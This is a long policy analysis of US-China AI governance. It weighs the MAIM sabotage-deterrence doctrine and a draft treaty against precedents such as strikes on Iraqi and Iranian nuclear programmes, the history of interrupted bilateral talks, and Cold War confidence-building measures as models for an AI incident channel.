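The draft treaty would not solve the veto problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Inspecting a suspected site at short notice would require consensus on an executive council whose original members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. An attack would not need the council's approval, because the council would review it only afterwards. If China refused an inspection, the United States could therefore bomb the site based on its own intelligence and still say it was following the treaty.

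Scher and colleagues reply that governments would use force in such a case with or without a treaty, and that writing the conditions down makes abuse less likely. They also think a deterrent works better if everyone knows about it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that an agreement may not need military provisions, because once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the fear of conflict might be enough to enforce the agreement. That works only if every leader with the necessary chips comes to share the fear, and the draft includes military provisions to deal with leaders who don't.

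### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that a state can't see when a rival has crossed the limit. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres, which satellites and customs records can reveal, are a poor guide to progress. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that relied more on better algorithms than on extra hardware. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, for example, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

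Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is secretly attempting an intelligence recursion, and that spies would report one in 90% of real cases but also in 10% of harmless ones. After a report, the probability is

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

so about five reports in six would be false. Whether the state should attack anyway depends on what it could lose. If an attack would certainly work, and the rival's success would be ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking, then attacking is the better choice at any probability above 10%, and the report is enough. If the attack could lead to a nuclear war, and its expected consequences were half as bad as the rival's success, the state would need to be more than 50% sure. The belief that superintelligence means total defeat, which gives MAIM its force, is therefore also what would make false alarms so dangerous.

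Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to check. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because a country knows when its power grid has failed, whereas a government looking for a secret research project may have only an intelligence report to go on.

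In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that the scheme is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and a developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier copy. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which is easier to monitor.

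Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on, but they think delaying it would still be worthwhile. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid being attacked. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage can slow a rival down, but a much less convincing one that it can stop a rival that believes its survival depends on winning. Abecassis expects that only threats against targets unrelated to AI would deter such a rival.

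Threats could also start the race or the war they are meant to prevent. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack as soon as it gets close to superintelligence, and so plans to attack first. Researchers at RAND have called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of them, Mazarr, suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

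Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself, and that the real aggression is seeking total dominance. They're right that a frightened government might consider an attack even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. But a doctrine also encourages governments to prepare for one. Malicious software hidden in a rival's data centres and power stations would be equally useful for enforcing a limit on AI and for opening a war over Taiwan. If the rival discovered the software, it could not tell which purpose was intended.

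In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the probability of each stage of the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%.

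His numbers also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the case that matters most here. These are one researcher's guesses, and a refusal would not always mean war. Still, someone who accepts them should expect two such failures for every three successes.

### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

States have several times used force over limits on nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them to check that they aren't trying. When force follows a dispute over compliance, the dispute may have led to it, or a government that had already decided to attack may have used the dispute as a pretext.

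On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and the inspectors had reported no violation. Israel argued that inspections could not be trusted to stop Iraq from building a bomb later, so it was attacking a capability it feared rather than responding to a breach of the rules. The MIRI draft relies on a similar claim that self-defence can justify acting before a threat has materialised. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq went on to enrich uranium in secret, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

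Compliance mattered more in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after UN inspectors reported that it was obstructing them. Scher and colleagues cite this campaign as a precedent for protective actions. The precedent is discouraging because the inspectors left before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

Weapons inspectors had been back in Iraq for four months when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and a British government memo from July 2002 recorded that Washington already saw war as inevitable. The dispute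 over compliance mostly served to justify the war, and it could do so because Iraq had cheated before and could not prove that it had stopped. A government accused of secret AI research might find it even harder to prove that it had stopped, since an algorithm leaves less evidence than a uranium plant.

Iran's case best supports the view that a dispute over limits can lead to force. In 2015 it accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran then far exceeded the limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

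The board's finding can't have caused an attack that Israel had been preparing for months. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had given the order to prepare in November 2024. The underlying dispute over enrichment is harder to rule out as a cause. Israel and Iran were already enemies and had fired missiles at each other in 2024, so the dispute seems to have accelerated an existing conflict between them. It seems closer to a cause of the American attack, because the bombers were sent to destroy enrichment plants and Washington would have had little reason to send them if Iran had kept to the limits.

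The attacks did great damage but also ended most inspections. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors see. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that another war began on 28 February 2026 and that attacks hit nuclear sites again.

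The two sides now disagree over who is to blame for the loss of monitoring. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but bombing did interrupt inspections in both Iraq and Iran. A treaty that relied on inspectors to verify limits on AI could lose them the first time a member used force.

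### Why the United States and China are a harder case

In all these cases the target had no nuclear weapons, and the attackers were much stronger or at least had little to fear from it. The closest precedent for an attack on a great power's programme dates from the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and his co-authors note, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council responded with sanctions.

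Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025 without using theirs. A strike on a remote data centre might stay similarly limited, which is one reason for building data centres in remote places. But Delaney points out that AI is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim might see the attack as much larger than the attacker intended.

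Iraq and Iran had also accepted limits and promised to admit inspectors, so their accusers could at least cite an agreement. The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on training AI models. If one attacked the other, it would be enforcing a rule it had made itself, and the other would probably see the attack as aggression. The attack would also be unlikely to cause the years of delay that bombing a uranium plant might, because both countries have many data centres and large pools of researchers. Neither would have much reason to accept limits after being attacked.

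Mutual vulnerability could instead make an agreement more likely. Iraq had no means of stopping Israel's own nuclear programme, but the United States and China could each damage the other's AI industry. Each might therefore accept limits that also bound its rival, provided both governments wanted an agreement before either used force.

An attack on data centres looks most plausible during a war that started for some other reason. Delaney thinks it would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. By then, a dispute over AI limits would add targets to the war rather than cause it.

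The precedents fit better if the United States and China agree on a limit and a weaker country rejects it. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers could bring in most other countries and suppress the rest. A country that started training a forbidden model would then be much like Iraq or Iran, facing stronger states that have their own intelligence, a treaty to cite and little fear of retaliation. In that case, a dispute over an AI rule could lead directly to bombing, and the accusation could be wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003.

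## How other quarrels interrupt AI safety talks

Even a dispute that provokes no one to fight can make war more likely if it closes the channels governments would use to calm a crisis. The crisis may be unrelated to the dispute. If China stops taking calls from the American military after a quarrel over Taiwan, and two ships collide six months later, the officers who could have explained the collision have no one to talk to.

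The risk depends heavily on how long a channel stays closed. Suppose incidents that a phone call could settle happen at random, once every two years on average. The chance of at least one during a 15-month closure is 1 − e^(−15/24), or about 46%, compared with about 17% for a closure of four and a half months. The real chances are probably higher, because governments tend to close channels when relations are already bad and incidents are more likely.

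### Three interruptions

China and the United States broke off talks three times between 2022 and 2024.

| Date | Cause | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of migrants | Climate talks in November 2022; military and drugs talks in January 2024, after the leaders agreed to them in November 2023 |
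| 3 February 2023 | A Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States | Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing; China then refused a call from the US defence secretary | Blinken went in June 2023; the defence chiefs spoke in April 2024 |
| 17 July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | China halted talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which had held one round | Not before the Biden administration ended in January 2025 |

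The balloon arrived while most of the military talks were still suspended because of Pelosi's visit. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. No fighting followed, but the two countries had set up military contacts for incidents like this.

None of these quarrels began as a dispute over rules, though one rule helped keep a channel closed. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese general, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian fighter jets and missiles. Li became defence minister in March 2023, and Beijing cited the sanctions when it refused a meeting between him and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, in Singapore that June. Washington said the sanctions didn't prevent official meetings. The two men shook hands at a dinner on 2 June, and the next day a Chinese destroyer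 cut across the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait, passing about 140 metres away. Beijing had been refusing such contact before Li took office, so the sanctions probably did no more than prolong the closure. But they gave China a public reason to refuse, which Washington could remove only by backing down.

### From Geneva to a long silence

At their meeting in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi restored the military channels and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. On the same day, Biden announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, including 100% on electric cars.

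The dispute over AI rules took up part of the agenda at the Geneva talks but didn't stop them. A contributor to ChinaFile's collection of expert comments, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, says that the talks made no meaningful progress and that China sent foreign ministry officials instead of technical experts to lead its side.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The leaders could still agree on this sentence even though China had halted the arms control talks four months earlier and their specialists weren't meeting.

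The next official session on AI came 28 months after Geneva. Donald Trump took office two months after Lima, and his administration at first opposed restrictions on American AI developers, which left it little to discuss with Beijing. The gap was longer than any of the closures that China announced, and it occurred without either government breaking off talks.

### Why Washington changed its mind

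In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to the same ChinaFile contributor, members of the administration then began to say that some regulation might be prudent, and the executive order on voluntary testing followed. Another contributor reports that Chinese officials tried and failed to get access to Mythos, and that the model increased China's concern about its cyber defences and its urgency to build comparable offensive tools.

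US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason when Trump visited Beijing in May. He said the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He also said the talks aimed to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. The two reasons are compatible. A government that fears criminals and terrorists shares a problem with its rival, and it worries less about being constrained by an agreement if it thinks it is ahead. But if Washington is talking because it leads, a strong Chinese model could reduce its interest in talks even as the shared danger grew.

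The Beijing summit went ahead despite several other quarrels. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on three Chinese firms accused of supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike US forces, and on refineries that bought Iranian oil. China had ordered its companies to ignore the oil sanctions. The White House had also just accused Chinese firms of copying American AI models on an industrial scale.

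The United States and China agreed in Beijing to hold AI talks but announced few details in the next two months. In July some former American officials argued that the talks were worth having even without an agreement. One of them, the former export control attaché Jeannette Chu, said they would show Washington where China was going with AI and what its vulnerabilities were (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The chance to learn this gives the United States a reason to keep talking during a quarrel, but it also gives China an equally good reason to send people who know little.

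Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, 12 days after American agencies had named six Chinese companies in their advisory on distillation. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 26 September their governments published nearly identical texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents. The American text used the term "super intelligence" and scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text used "AI" and "in November 2026".

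### Two tests in the autumn

China proposed controls on exports of AI technology three weeks later, on 16 October. Washington did not withdraw from the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it and hoped to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was a mild test of whether other quarrels interrupt AI safety talks, because the controls were still a draft, were not aimed at the United States in particular, and threatened no American company with an immediate loss.

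The American rule on remote access to chips was a harder case, because the Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet. The same day, China's foreign ministry was also asked about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. A spokeswoman criticised exclusive groupings but said the two sides were staying in touch about the summit, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The leaders met despite a threat of countermeasures from China's commerce ministry.

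Xi had strong reasons not to cancel. He was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, and a quarrel with the most prominent guest would have spoiled the event. The meeting is good evidence that the chip rule didn't break relations between the leaders, but weaker evidence about the AI dialogue, which depends on officials' work between summits.

On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the U.S.-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports. The two governments still had not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December.

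The leaders discussed AI on 19 November, which both governments could count as the promised exchange. If the governments had also planned a meeting of officials, it seems to have been delayed or held in private. The chip rule might explain a delay, but so might the American midterm elections or slow staffing decisions. A dialogue that lapses this way is harder to defend than one that a government publicly suspends, because nobody has to give a reason and there is no decision to reverse.

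### What the governments put in writing

The most concrete result of the Shenzhen meeting was an understanding about military AI, which is known from American accounts. Bessent told CNBC in a television interview on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported Xi as saying, more broadly, that AI must stay under human control.

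In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement in two narrower ways. He said AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The second of these, the narrowest version, would allow a commander to approve an attack by a hundred drones and let software choose every target, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The broadest version would require a person to take part in each choice of target.

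The Lima statement was much narrower, covering only the use of nuclear weapons, but it appeared in both governments' accounts and left little doubt about which decision it meant. An American official who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would be relying on an American account of it. Beijing could answer that Xi had agreed to something else, and the two governments could then end up in a dispute over the understanding itself.

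The September texts are firmer. Both governments published them, and they commit the two countries to a dialogue and an incident channel, but they do not specify who will run the channel or what counts as an incident. The two militaries also agreed that month to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

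### Why the dialogue has lasted

Trump and Xi have a personal stake in getting along. In November 2025, Bessent already expected up to four meetings between them in 2026 and said he felt very good about their relationship, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This helps explain why meetings go ahead despite bad news, but not why the leaders put AI on the agenda, since Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

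Fear of powerful models explains the subject and timing of the talks much better. The administration had shown little interest in such talks before Mythos was announced, but agreed to them within weeks. Still, governments that were very frightened would probably have settled by now who answers the phone. Fear can also encourage competition, as it did when Chinese cybersecurity companies responded to Mythos by looking for tools of their own.

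The two governments agreed to their truce in Busan in October 2025, half a year before Mythos, because each could badly hurt the other's industry. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* interprets Xi's approach in May as an attempt to extend that truce, gain time, and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, Beijing has good reason to tolerate a chip rule without walking out of talks, at least until the truce expires on 10 January.

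The likeliest explanation combines these. Economic need gave the two governments a reason to keep meeting, Mythos gave them a reason to discuss AI, and the leaders' friendliness made it easier to ignore quarrels that would once have led them to cancel a trip. The economic need and the friendliness could disappear quickly. Analysts quoted in Emarat Al Youm's *ترامب يستمتع بالضجة الإعلامية.. وشي يعزز موقفه في قمة الصين* (2026), a Reuters report in Arabic, think Trump gained little from the year's three summits while Xi strengthened his position. If Trump comes to agree with them, he may be less willing to overlook the next provocation.

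Taiwan caused two of the three earlier interruptions, and the AI dialogue has not yet faced a serious crisis there. A large American arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025 led to Chinese military exercises but didn't prevent Trump's visit to Beijing the following May. That is encouraging, but the AI dialogue did not exist at the time of the sale, so Beijing could not have cut it off in response.

### The Treasury's double role

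Bessent leads the American side in both the trade and AI talks. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats led the Chinese side at the 2024 talks in Geneva.

Past interruptions suggest that AI talks get some protection from sharing staff and a calendar with economic talks. None of China's eight measures after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan affected economic talks. US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met her Chinese counterpart in Zurich in January 2023, while military talks were still closed, and financial officials from the two countries met in Shanghai a month after China halted arms control talks in 2024. Beijing seems to cut the talks that Washington values more than Beijing does. It values economic talks highly, so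 in a dispute over Taiwan it is less likely to cut an AI dialogue tied to them.

Moving an AI dialogue into trade talks could cause it to end if the truce collapses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dialogue run by diplomats has a 30% chance of being interrupted in a given year, and that moving it into the trade talks cuts this to 10% as long as the truce holds. If the truce has a 25% chance of collapsing, and its collapse would end the dialogue, the total chance of an interruption is 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or about 33%, which is slightly worse than before. The move helps only if the chance of a collapse is below about 22%.

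Using the same negotiators for AI and trade also makes linkage easier, meaning that one side can make progress on one issue depend on conduct in another. The critics mentioned in ChinaFile expect China to use AI talks to object to export controls, as it did in Geneva, and a trade negotiator handles both issues. Washington could also link the two by offering Beijing a safety agreement in place of a tariff cut. Bessent insists that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. This is a claim of insulation, an arrangement that keeps quarrels on other issues from stopping the talks. He made it in an interview that also covered chip licences and tariffs.

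The Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Bessent has voiced differences with its head, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. The separation between departments may have helped in November, because Beijing could protest to one while talking to another, but it also limits what Bessent can promise. The affiliates rule followed the Madrid talks within weeks, so Chinese negotiators have little reason to believe that a friendly conversation with the Treasury will restrain Commerce.

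Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss the future of the truce. The AI dialogue is now part of the trade talks, so a breakdown in Miami would show whether it can continue without them.

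## Measures that could protect AI safety talks

Some talks between rivals have continued through far worse disputes than the one over chips. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Similar talks between the American and Chinese militaries have stopped more than once. Both sets of talks are confidence-building measures. These are limited steps, such as advance notice or a direct line, that make the two sides less likely to misread each other without restricting what either can build.

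### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other. Aircraft flew low over warships, ships shouldered one another aside, and both sides rehearsed attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how a Soviet bomber crashed in May 1968 while making repeated close passes at an American carrier, killing the bomber's crew. Washington had proposed talks that March, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two sessions of nine days each, which *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* (Smith) credits to their practical approach and the lack of political attention. The two navies' leaders signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

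Its rules cover behaviour at close quarters:

- Ships keep far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision and don't hinder the other side's formations.
- A ship that is watching another must not endanger it or get in its way.
- Nobody may simulate an attack, launch objects towards the other side's ships, light up their bridges or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each navy gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything it plans at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

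The navies also handle complaints through their own channel, the naval attachés in each capital, and delegations meet every year to review how the rules are working. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement doesn't limit the number of ships or weapons. It also left both navies free to keep spying on each other.

Pedrozo reports that incidents between American and Soviet forces at sea fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement was not the only cause, because relations were also improving at the time. Better evidence comes from the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides and had no serious incident. Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, argues that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation and did not ease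 the tension. That may well be true, but reducing collisions was worthwhile even if the two countries stayed as hostile as before.

In the spring of 1980, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due to start in Moscow on 12 May. Washington was protesting against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it also accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times that April around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked his colleagues out of a postponement. Cifrino argued that Moscow could treat it as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County. The delegation went to Moscow, where its hosts kept pointing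 out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. According to Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, the United States protested through the channel set up by the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the harassment stopped. At the next review the Soviet delegation made a special effort to repair the damage. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy prized the agreement because no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart.

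The reviews were private, which made it easier to speak frankly. An American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) did not settle who had the right to sail where. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. But American and Russian officers were still holding consultations under the agreement in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea (U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019)).

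### The hotline and the Stockholm thresholds

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text instead of speech so that leaders had time to think and translators could be accurate, and operators tested it around the clock. In June 1967 Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft flying towards the Arab-Israeli fighting were going to help an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without that message, Soviet leaders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

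The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and Washington and Beijing announced a similar one in April 1998. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS, reports that Beijing left calls on that line unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after American and Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice before a call. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a former American diplomat, warns that mechanisms that exist on paper can go unused.

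In Europe, the problem was that a large military exercise looks much like preparation for an invasion. In September 1986, in Stockholm, 35 states agreed to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers once the number of troops reached 17,000. Any of them could also demand an inspection at short notice, which the host could not refuse. Governments accepted these rules after eleven years under a weaker 1975 arrangement, which called for only 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops and had no inspections.

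Stockholm's thresholds worked because troops and tanks are easy to count. A general who planned an exercise with 14,000 troops knew he had to announce it, and neighbouring states knew they had reason to worry if he didn't.

### The 1998 US-China agreement

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Like the 1972 agreement, it provides for regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air, but it has no detailed rules of behaviour. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) found that the Americans wanted it to produce procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

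The U.S.-China military safety talks have been easy to interrupt. Military contacts stopped for more than a year after the 2001 collision, although the two sides held a special session in Guam that September. China put the regular talks on hold after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 (Bela, in *China and US revive military safety talks*). The April 2024 session in Honolulu was the first since December 2021 (Clark, in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*).

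Trade disputes have done less damage to talks between the U.S. and Chinese militaries. The two sides met in April 2025, as the tariff war began, and again that November, according to Reuters. They met once more in Honolulu in May 2026 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026). The record suggests that quarrels over Taiwan and military encounters can disrupt these talks, but that the talks can continue during a quarrel over trade rules.

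Redden and Saunders blame the dangerous encounters on China's interests, which differed from the Soviet Union's, rather than on the weaker rules, since other codes of conduct already covered most of what American and Chinese ships do. By 1970 Soviet ships were operating near American ones all over the world, so each navy could harass the other and both stood to gain from restraint. A Soviet interpreter confided that his admirals also worried about their own inexperienced captains. China, by contrast, was harassing American surveillance ships near its own coast and wanted them to feel unsafe so that they would leave. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but "we care about national security more".

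In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought this might change within 10 to 15 years as China's navy grew. China had no aircraft carrier in service then and now has three, so more of its ships are far from home and exposed to the same treatment. That may be one reason the talks have been regular since 2024, though the better relationship between the two leaders since late 2025 could also explain it.

### What made some talks last

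A state that values talks less than its rival can punish the rival by walking out, because it loses less. Suppose talks are worth 8 a year to Washington and 2 to Beijing. If Beijing suspends them for a year, it loses 2 and Washington loses 8. If the talks are worth 5 to each, both lose equally and suspension is a poor punishment. Talks therefore last longer when each side benefits from them directly and neither appears to be doing the other a favour. Karson and Koh similarly think the best protection against Chinese demands for concessions is for both governments to see roughly the same danger from AI.

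Limiting talks to a narrow subject helps protect them because it gives officials a reason to ignore other disputes. The Soviet admirals could say that Afghanistan had nothing to do with them, which a foreign minister could not have said.

It also matters that the people in the room can change what happens afterwards. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet harassment stopped after his officers raised it at the annual review, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Diplomats would have had to persuade someone else to make such changes.

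When talks have a fixed calendar, governments have to justify cancelling a meeting rather than holding one. In 1980, for example, Washington would have had to explain why it was cancelling a meeting that the agreement required. Without set dates, officials can let talks lapse without deciding anything, as happened with the AI dialogue after Geneva.

These features may partly result from goodwill, since navies that had already decided to stop bumping into each other would have found it easy to agree on a narrow subject and meet every year. But the 1980 episode suggests that the design had some effect of its own, because officials wanted to postpone the review and lost the argument because of what the text required.

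### The incident channel

The idea of applying these methods to AI goes back at least to 2021, when Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, published a list of possible confidence-building measures. The list included an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, similar to the 1972 agreement, and strict human control over nuclear launches, which Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, adds incident notification and joint verification.

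The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone", is the closest they have come to adopting the idea. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the discussion. The September texts did not specify who will run the channel or what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes, neither government had said by mid-November what should happen after an alert.

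Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* explains why staffing the talks is hard. In both countries, authority rests with people who don't know how to test advanced models. Treasury leads the American side, but it has little background in AI and Bessent's staff is small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the government's testing expertise but can't stop a company from releasing a model. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days in the job. China has several institutes that test models, but none has clear authority to act on the results. In Asia Society's view, the 2024 Geneva dialogue lapsed mainly because generalists ran it.

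Karson and Koh want civilians to run the channel, because military contacts are usually the first to be disrupted in a political crisis. They would put the State Department in charge on the American side, with CAISI supplying the expertise. The State Department already runs a centre for exchanging notices with Moscow about nuclear forces. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Karson and Koh also want regular exchanges in quiet times, so that the people at each end know each other and the equipment works.

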